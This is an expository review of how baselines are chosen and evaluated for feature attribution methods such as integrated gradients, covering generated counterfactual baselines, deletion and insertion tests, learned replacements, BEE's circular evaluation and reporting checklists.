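A reading of 40 is a medical emergency, but a zero baseline makes it look protective because a reading of 0 would be even more dangerous. Using a normal reading as the baseline gives scores that a doctor can use. A healthy reading then gets no credit, which is right if the doctor wants to know what is wrong with the patient. To find out why the patient is at lower risk than others on the ward, she needs to use those other patients as the baseline.

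Tables also contain categories. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, give the example of a column with the codes 0, 1, 2 and 3, where 0 is itself a category. They compared six kinds of baseline on five data sets: motion sensors, card fraud, crime in US communities, spam, and defendants' risk of reoffending (COMPAS). They scored the features with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two Shapley-based methods. In each case, they replaced the highest-scored features with random noise and measured how much the model's accuracy fell.

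No baseline was best everywhere. A constant, a blurred row, Gaussian noise around the row and the average of training examples generally did well. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random control. Haug and colleagues suggest that these two produce rows unlike any in the data. In a table of card payments, for example, an amount drawn uniformly between the smallest and largest payments would usually be far larger than a typical payment.

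The good result for a constant baseline is weak evidence for using zero. Haug and his co-authors had rescaled every continuous column to a mean of zero, so zero was the average value in each. In a table with unscaled columns, zero could be as unrealistic as it is for blood sugar.

### Why an apple and not an orange

Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers need only one uninformative baseline, because the classes already supply the comparison. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2020) disagree in *GANMEX*, because they want to explain why a classifier outputs one class rather than a specific alternative. Roundness may explain "apple", but oranges are also round, so only colour should explain "apple and not orange".

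The usual approach is to keep the zero baseline and explain the difference between the two class scores. A small model shows why this can fail. Let r be roundness, from 0 to 1, and let c be colour, from −1 for red to +1 for orange. The apple score is r(1 − c)/2 and the orange score is r(1 + c)/2, so the apple score minus the orange score is −rc. For a red apple, r = 1 and c = −1, so the difference is 1.

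| Baseline | Difference at the baseline | Attribution to roundness | Attribution to colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (r = 0, c = 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| An orange (r = 1, c = 1) | −1 | 0 | 2 |

Both rows explain the same output, so the baseline still matters even when the two classes are named. Only the baseline that is an orange removes the shape that the two fruits share.

For photographs, the ideal baseline is an image of the other class that otherwise resembles the input. The training set may not contain one. The nearest training image is often quite different, and a randomly chosen image changes the background too. Shih and colleagues therefore generate the baseline, looking for

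$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\; \big(\,\|x - \tilde{x}\| - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_t(\tilde{x})\,\big)$$

where R is the probability that the image is realistic and S_t is the classifier's probability for the other class, t. The first term keeps the baseline close to the input.

Shih and his co-authors adapt StarGAN, a network that turns a picture of one class into a picture of another. During training, a second network learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realism. StarGAN normally trains its own classifier to check whether a picture belongs to the new class. Shih and his co-authors replace it with the classifier under study, so that the baseline reflects what that classifier recognises as an orange, and they add a penalty for differing from the input. When the classifier under study was left out of the training, the method failed a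 test of whether heatmaps change when that classifier's weights are randomised.

A good baseline for explaining why a handwritten digit is a 0 and not a 6 keeps the C-shaped left side, erases the top right and closes the lower loop. Shih and colleagues report that their generator produced such baselines, while the closest 6 in the training set usually differed more from the input. They also report that their baselines performed better than existing ones on several measures. The realism term guards against changes that people can't see, as the smoothness penalty does in FRInGe.

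### A healthy version of the same patient

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to medicine, where a disease can consist of something missing. Manometry measures pressure along the oesophagus during a swallow, and some disorders show up as weak or absent contractions. An all-zero baseline also has no contractions, so it matches the feature that defines these disorders.

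Their baseline is a healthy-looking version of the patient's own recording. They make it with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code:

1. Encode the patient's image.
2. Adjust the code in the direction that makes the classifier more confident that the decoded image is normal.
3. Stop when that confidence reaches a set level.
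4. Decode the result and use it as the baseline for integrated gradients.

Starting from the patient's own code keeps the baseline similar to the image. A variant averages over 50 baselines with slightly different codes.

Geiger and colleagues tested the method on manometry recordings, chest X-rays with a collapsed lung and brain scans with tumours. Medical annotations marked the diseased area in each image. The table gives the probability that a pixel inside that area scores higher than one outside, where 0.5 is chance:

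| Baseline | Manometry | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All ones | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Blurred copy | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 50 training images | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| One healthy version | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 healthy versions | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The healthy version clearly helped only with manometry, the case that motivated it. On the X-rays, a plain white image did best. A collapsed lung can appear as a dark region, and dark pixels differ most from a white baseline. The tumours were mostly bright, and for them a black image did as well as a single healthy version. If a disease has a known brightness, an image of the opposite brightness can apparently work as the baseline, without a generator.

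The healthy versions also reduced stray attribution, but at best 73% of attribution still fell outside the marked area for manometry, 86% for chest X-rays and 61% for brain scans. One likely reason is that the autoencoder never rebuilds an image perfectly. The baseline therefore differs from the input in fine detail as well as in the disease, and those extra differences can also receive attribution. Geiger and his co-authors acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the generator and that theirs sometimes failed on the X-rays.

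### What the comparison costs

Integrated gradients makes no distinction between the input and the baseline except in sign. The line between the two images is the same in both directions, so swapping them leaves the average gradients unchanged and reverses every difference:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = -\,\mathrm{IG}_i(x', x)$$

The map that explains why 2022 was cooler than 2025 therefore also explains, with the signs reversed, why 2025 was warmer. Shapley values from a single baseline have the same property. Each score depends on both inputs, and the score alone doesn't show which of the two it came from. In the digit example, a blank area of the 0 can get a score because the 6 has a stroke there.

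This objection is valid if the user asked about only one of the two, as when a heatmap for an elephant shows traces of a microscope. In the digit example, though, the user asked about the 6, and the score in the blank area is part of the answer.

The objection also holds when a developer wants to find everything a model relies on. If an X-ray and its healthy version carry the same hospital label, the label gets no credit, even if the classifier uses it as a sign of disease.

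Generated baselines also make scores harder to compare, because every input gets its own baseline. Two patients' scores then refer to two different healthy versions, and a difference between the scores may come from the baselines. Comparing two classifiers is even harder because the generated baseline also depends on the classifier. The average of 1850–1880 avoids both problems because it can stay the same for every year and every network.

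When we specify both the input and what to compare it with, the information in the baseline is the purpose of the method. We still have to choose the right comparison. The moving company could truthfully report that being male added only 0.05 to the man's score compared with its applicants, and the regulator that it added 1 compared with a woman who lifts well. An investigation into discrimination needs the regulator's figure.

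## Deletion tests on image classifiers

A developer who wants to know which pixels a classifier relies on often has no obvious baseline, because a black image, a blurred copy and a set of training photographs all seem reasonable. Researchers therefore try to choose a baseline by experiment, usually with a deletion or an insertion test.

A deletion test works as follows:

1. Compute the attribution scores for a photograph and sort the pixels from highest to lowest.
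2. Replace the highest-scored pixels, for example the first 1%, with another value and record the network's output for the class.
3. Replace the next 1% and record the output again, until nothing of the photograph is left.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels replaced and measure the area under the curve.

In a deletion test, if the highest-scored pixels are the ones that matter, the classifier's output falls early and the area under the output curve is small. An insertion test starts from an image made only of replacement values and restores the highest-scored pixels first, so a large area is better. To compare baselines, a researcher computes a set of scores with each one and runs the same test on every set. Both tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect a baseline that produces the right order but the wrong values.

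### The baseline inside the test

The replacement value in the second step is also a baseline, and it can decide the result. For example, the linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ outputs 7 at the input (1, 4). One analyst computes integrated gradients from zeros, and another from the data's average values, (0, 3). The deletion score below is the sum of the outputs after the first and second removals, and lower is better.

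| Baseline for the scores | Attributions to x₁ and x₂ | Removed first | Deletion score, zeros as replacement | Deletion score, averages as replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 3 and 4 | x₂ | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Averages | 3 and 1 | x₁ | 4 + 0 = 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

Each baseline gets the best score on the deletion test that uses it as the replacement. This happens in every linear model, because replacing feature i with a fixed value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is the feature's integrated-gradients score from the baseline r. The deletion score is lowest, and so best, when the features that cause the largest drops are replaced first, so no order can score better than the one from the matching baseline.

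The ablation tests in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggest that something similar happens in a real network. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee took 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly and ranked the pixels using each of their baselines, plus a random ranking as a control. They then replaced the highest-scored pixels with either the mean or pixels from a blurred copy.

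Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines with both replacements. The blurred baseline matched them when the replacement was also a blurred image. In that case, the baseline and the replacement were the same image because they had the same blur width.

Sturmfels and colleagues also tried removing a whole box of pixels, because a single pixel's neighbours reveal much of its value. They centred the box on the heatmap's centre of mass. All the baselines then performed about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, probably because objects tend to be in the middle of photographs and so is the centre of mass of a random heatmap.

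They did not pick a best baseline. They wondered whether uniform noise would score better if the test also used noise as the replacement, and whether training images would score better if the test pasted in parts of other photographs. They gave every method 500 samples, although a single-colour baseline needs fewer than a distribution does, and they tried only one width of blur and one strength of Gaussian noise. They also repeated Hooker and colleagues' objection that the output may fall because the altered photographs are unusual, a problem that more tests of this kind can't resolve.

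Sarpong and Commey nevertheless cite this article when they write that a zero baseline is "almost always wrong" for images and that a blurred or average image suits them better. The article shows why a black baseline can fail, but its tests don't support a general rule in favour of blur.

### Rankings that change with the replacement

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the replacement value. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the deletion test with different replacements. These included noise, single values such as zero or the median, local averages, shuffled pixels, and images that keep only part of the photograph's frequencies.

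The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement and was equally unstable for a vision transformer. A researcher who wanted a particular method to come first could therefore look for a replacement that favours it, and readers would not notice unless the paper also reported results for other replacements.

Insertion rankings looked more stable on ResNet50, across 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data. They measured the distance at each step between the altered image and the nearest training image, using the network's internal features. An insertion test starts from an image with no photograph in it. In a deletion test, the network's output falls quickly, so most of the score comes from early steps, when the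 photograph is largely intact.

They conclude that insertion gives the highest score to whichever method most quickly makes the image look normal to the network, regardless of the replacement. This would explain the agreement between replacements, although they don't test the explanation separately. If the explanation is right, the stable ranking measures how the network recovers from strange inputs, which may have little to do with why it gave the original photograph its label.

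Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, and found that this made the rankings of six methods more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested 12 methods with a wider choice of replacements, and found that the combined ranking still depended on the replacement. DiffID, the metric used in the baseline comparison for spectral integrated gradients, makes the same subtraction, so it may have the same weakness.

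### The linear demonstration

Picard and colleagues also use a linear model to show that the instability doesn't come from the complexity of neural networks. For an output w·x + b, with deleted features set to zero, they prove that four methods achieve the lowest possible deletion score: gradient-times-input, integrated gradients from zero, occlusion with zero, and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks. All four rank the features by wᵢxᵢ.

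Their second case adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each removed feature. They state that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are then best because both rank the features by weight alone, but this gets the sign wrong. The added number averages ½, so removing feature i changes the output by ½wᵢ on average, and removing a feature with a large positive weight raises the output. Keeping the output low requires removing the features with the smallest weights first, which is the reverse of the gradient's order.

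For example, take f = 3x₁ + x₂ at (2, 1), where the output is again 7. With zeros, removing x₁ first gives a deletion score of 1 + 0 = 1, and removing x₂ first gives 6 + 0 = 6. With the added noise, the average scores are 8.5 + 9 = 17.5 for removing x₁ first and 7.5 + 9 = 16.5 for removing x₂ first. The error changes which methods score best under noise, but the best order still depends on the replacement. Some replacements also represent absence poorly. With the added noise, the average output rises as the test "removes" the evidence for it.

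### Learning a replacement from the network

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information and to keep the image close to the training data. They measure the information removed by how far the network's logits fall, and closeness by the distance to the nearest training image. None of the existing replacements did well on both. Those that removed more information also moved the image further from the training data.

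Filling the deleted region with a generative model can restore the evidence that a deletion test is meant to remove. For example, a classifier may recognise huskies by the snow behind them. When the test removes the snow, the generative model paints it back in because snow fits the rest of the picture. When the test removes the dog, the model may fill that space with snow as well, which adds evidence for the husky label instead of removing it. Language models cause the same problem when they restore a predictable word.

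They propose one replacement image per network, chosen so that the network detects nothing in it. Let h(x) be the list of values that enter the network's last layer. They search for

$$x^* = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(r e^{i\varphi^*}\big), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\min_{\varphi} \big\| h\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi})\big) \big\|_2^2$$

where 𝓕⁻¹ turns a set of frequencies back into an image. The strength r of each frequency is fixed at the average for the data set, which keeps the image somewhat natural, and the search changes only the phases φ, which determine where the patterns fall. If h reaches zero, only the last layer's additive constants affect the logits.

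This condition is stricter than requiring an undecided prediction. Suppose x₁ and x₂ in the model with the logit x₁ − x₂ are the values that enter the last layer. Both (0, 0) and (5, 5) give a logit of 0, but the search accepts (0, 0) and rejects (5, 5), so strong evidence for two classes isn't treated as an absence of evidence. Evidence can still cancel out in an earlier layer.

The learned image achieved a better compromise between the two aims than the other replacements, but both measurements are biased in its favour. When a network's last layer receives zeros, little is left in the logits, and Picard and colleagues themselves point out that zero features limit the distance to the nearest training image. Both arguments also concern the complete replacement image, whereas in a deletion test the network receives a photograph with fragments of that image pasted in. The search does nothing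 to make such mixtures look ordinary.

A better compromise doesn't show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is more accurate. The search can also fail to find the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. The images differed widely between networks, so deletion scores for two networks would use different replacements.

### Replacements that favour one class

Picard and colleagues also gave networks images made entirely of the older replacements, and the networks confidently predicted some class for most of these images. This can distort a test, as with the all-zero time series, which most of Le Nguyen and Ifrim's classifiers also confidently assigned to one class.

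A deletion test that replaces readings with zeros ends with the all-zero series, which this classifier gives a 97% chance of being a fridge. If the original series is a kettle recognised with 99% confidence, the kettle score falls to 3% by the end of the test, and a good ranking of the readings makes it fall early. The score for a fridge recognised with 99% confidence ends at 97%, and if the half-replaced series also look like fridges, its curve stays almost flat whatever the ranking.

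An average over both appliances then depends almost entirely on the kettles. A method that picked the right readings for kettles but random ones for fridges would score about as well as one that was right for both. Separate curves for each class would reveal the failure on fridges. Crothers and colleagues found the same imbalance in text, where replacing words with [UNK] couldn't turn a harmless comment toxic.

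### Choosing the baseline by its test score

Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *BEE*, accept that different tests favour different baselines and let the test choose. Their method draws on five types of baseline: a constant, a blurred copy, uniform noise, Gaussian noise around the input, and training data. It applies them to the network's activations in its last convolutional or attention layer instead of to the pixels. The analyst first picks a metric, such as the deletion score, and the program learns which types do well on it:

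1. A helper network reads a photograph and, with some randomness, picks the type of baseline that looks most promising.
2. The program draws a baseline of that type and computes a heatmap from it, using gradients and activations along the path.
3. It scores the heatmap on the metric and turns the result into a reward of 1 or −1. For a continuous metric, a heatmap that ranks high among earlier ones is more likely to earn a 1.
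4. It updates its estimate of how well that type works for similar photographs.

After training on 5,000 photographs, the program draws eight baselines for each new photograph and keeps the heatmap with the best score:

$$m_{\mathrm{BEE}} = \arg\max_{m \in M} s(m)$$

Here M is the set of candidate heatmaps and s is the metric, with its sign reversed if lower values are better. An optional version keeps learning during these eight draws.

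On ResNet101 with ImageNet validation images, BEE without further learning had an insertion score of 51.2 (higher is better), compared with 39.9 for integrated gradients and 48.1 for Grad-CAM, the best of the other methods. Its deletion score (lower is better) was 11.2, compared with 13.5 for integrated gradients and 13.2 for the best of the other methods. BEE also had the best scores on the other six metrics.

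This comparison is circular because BEE selects the best of eight heatmaps using the same score that the paper then reports, while each competing method produces only one heatmap. Keeping the best of eight improves the score even if no baseline is better than any other. The highest of eight independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean. If the insertion scores for one photograph had a standard deviation of 2 points, selection alone would add about 2.8 points, nearly as much as BEE's 3.0-point lead over Grad-CAM.

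Training on separate photographs doesn't remove the circularity, because the selection happens on the test photograph itself. Barkan and colleagues report that the trends held with replacement values other than black, but a method that adapts to each test could be expected to do well on all of them.

In another, fairer experiment, they gave several sampling strategies up to 100 draws on each of 3,000 photographs and kept each strategy's best result so far. The learned strategy approached the results of the best baseline type much faster than choosing among the five types at random. This is good evidence that the program learns which baselines a metric favours. One could test whether it also gives better explanations by selecting the heatmap with one metric and reporting its score on another, or by checking the heatmap against a feature known to matter.

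The most useful result for choosing a baseline is the share of photographs on which each type produced the winning heatmap:

| Baseline type | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 41% | 19% |
| Uniform noise | 26% | 51% |
| Blurred copy | 9% | 24% |
| Constant | 13% | 4% |
| Training data | 11% | 2% |

Gaussian noise won most often on insertion and uniform noise on deletion, although both tests are supposed to measure whether a heatmap finds the important pixels. A baseline type's share of wins doesn't directly measure its quality, because the trained program may have drawn some types more often, giving them more chances to win. Training data may also be at a disadvantage because its heatmap is an average over several baselines. Averaging makes its scores vary less, and a contest for the single best draw favours variable scores. This may be part of why training data did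 so much worse here than in the tests by Sturmfels and colleagues.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining the network on the altered photographs so that they are familiar to it, as Pham and colleagues did with film reviews. If the highest-scored pixels are useful, replacing them should lower the retrained network's accuracy much more than replacing random ones. Sarpong and Commey also describe a companion test, which keeps only the highest-scored pixels and checks whether a network can still learn from them.

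Retraining takes a lot of compute. Comparing six baselines at five levels of removal means training 30 networks, plus five for the random control, not counting repeats to average out chance.

The result can also be wrong about the original network. Sturmfels and colleagues describe a data set with two highly correlated features and a model that uses only the first. A correct attribution gives all the credit to that feature. When the researcher removes it and trains a new model, that model learns from the second feature and is about as accurate as before, so the correct attribution looks useless. The test measures which features are useful in the data, including some that the original model may ignore.

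The replacement value still affects the test result after retraining. Suppose an attribution correctly gives the highest scores to the white strokes of a handwritten digit on a black background. Replacing those pixels with black erases the digit, so the attribution passes the test. Replacing them with grey lets a new network learn to classify grey digits. Its accuracy may hardly fall, in which case the attribution fails the test even though its scores are correct.

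### Planted features

The test using digits with a brightness-coded corner avoids this problem, because the researchers decided where the information was and confirmed that the network used it. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text in which Bastings and colleagues insert words that give away the label, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. This establishes what the original model uses without requiring replacement values.

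The design of the planted feature can still favour a baseline. If the feature is a white square, it can receive full attribution with a black baseline but receives none with a white one, and the reverse is true for a black square. A fair comparison therefore needs planted features of several colours, sizes and positions, preferably including some defined by something missing from the image. Even then, a baseline that works for a simple square may not work for the mixture of shapes and textures that a real network uses.

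A common check compares heatmaps from a trained network with those from a network with random weights, on the assumption that they should differ. Planted features can also expose a weakness in this check. Sturmfels and colleagues scattered noise over handwritten digits and made its brightness encode the label. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, yet its expected-gradients heatmaps looked the same as those from an untrained network. Both highlighted the noise, which was correct for the trained network. The check is still useful on ordinary data, but similar heatmaps don't prove that an explanation is wrong.

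### Attribution error

Cui and Fan reject removal tests altogether because removing one element ignores how it works together with the others. They give the example of a couple who have a child. There would be no child without the father, or without the mother, so a removal test gives each parent all the credit. They propose judging an explanation by its attribution error, the gap between the sum of the scores and F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues use this gap only to check numerical accuracy.

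The attribution error needs no replacement value beyond the baseline, and it detects a real fault. For DETR's class probabilities on 1,194 photographs, ODAM had an error of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1. Cui and Fan applied integrated gradients from a black image to the features of an early stage of the network and got an error of 0.27. At a later stage, the error was 0.03. They used 256 steps and repeated the worst cases with 2,000, so the error of 0.27 shows that numerical integration can fail in practice. They concede that the comparison with ODAM isn't strictly fair, because ODAM has a different, implicit baseline.

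The error isn't useful for choosing a baseline, because integrated gradients brings it close to zero from any baseline with enough steps. A small error also doesn't show that the scores are on the right pixels, since dividing F(x) − F(x′) equally among all the pixels gives an error of exactly zero. Cui and Fan don't use the error to rank baselines, since they let the user choose any baseline.

Infidelity, another metric in Sarpong and Commey's survey, is a stricter test. It changes the input at random many times and compares each change in output with the change that the attribution predicts. An equal split would usually fail this test. But the result depends on how the researcher changes the input, so adding small random noise can favour one attribution and removing whole features another. The survey also cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular metrics agree poorly, so a method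 that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

### What to report about a baseline

Since no test identifies the best baseline, readers need to know which one a researcher used. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, and several items concern the baseline:

- The baseline itself, such as zeros, an average or a blurred copy. For a distribution, authors should state where the samples come from and how many they drew.
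- What absence means in the method, for instance whether missing features take fixed values, values from background data, or values that fit the features still present.
- The path from the baseline to the input and the number of steps, or the way the program samples combinations of features.
- The numerical error, the random seeds and how much the scores vary between runs.
- At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with the known weaknesses that could affect the study.

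They also want authors to report the exact output being explained and any clipping or smoothing of the heatmap, because both affect how a reader should understand the baseline. The attribution scores for a logit and for a probability sum to different amounts, and a heatmap of absolute values hides whether a pixel counted for or against the class.

Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a fault only if researchers don't say which baseline they used, or present their result as the one correct attribution. This is a reasonable standard, and the checklist should apply it to the test as well. Their sample report for a ResNet-50 lists the baseline as a blur with a width of 30 pixels and the number of path steps as 200. It also lists an insertion score of 0.74 but doesn't name the image the insertion started from, even though they warn in their survey that the score depends on it.
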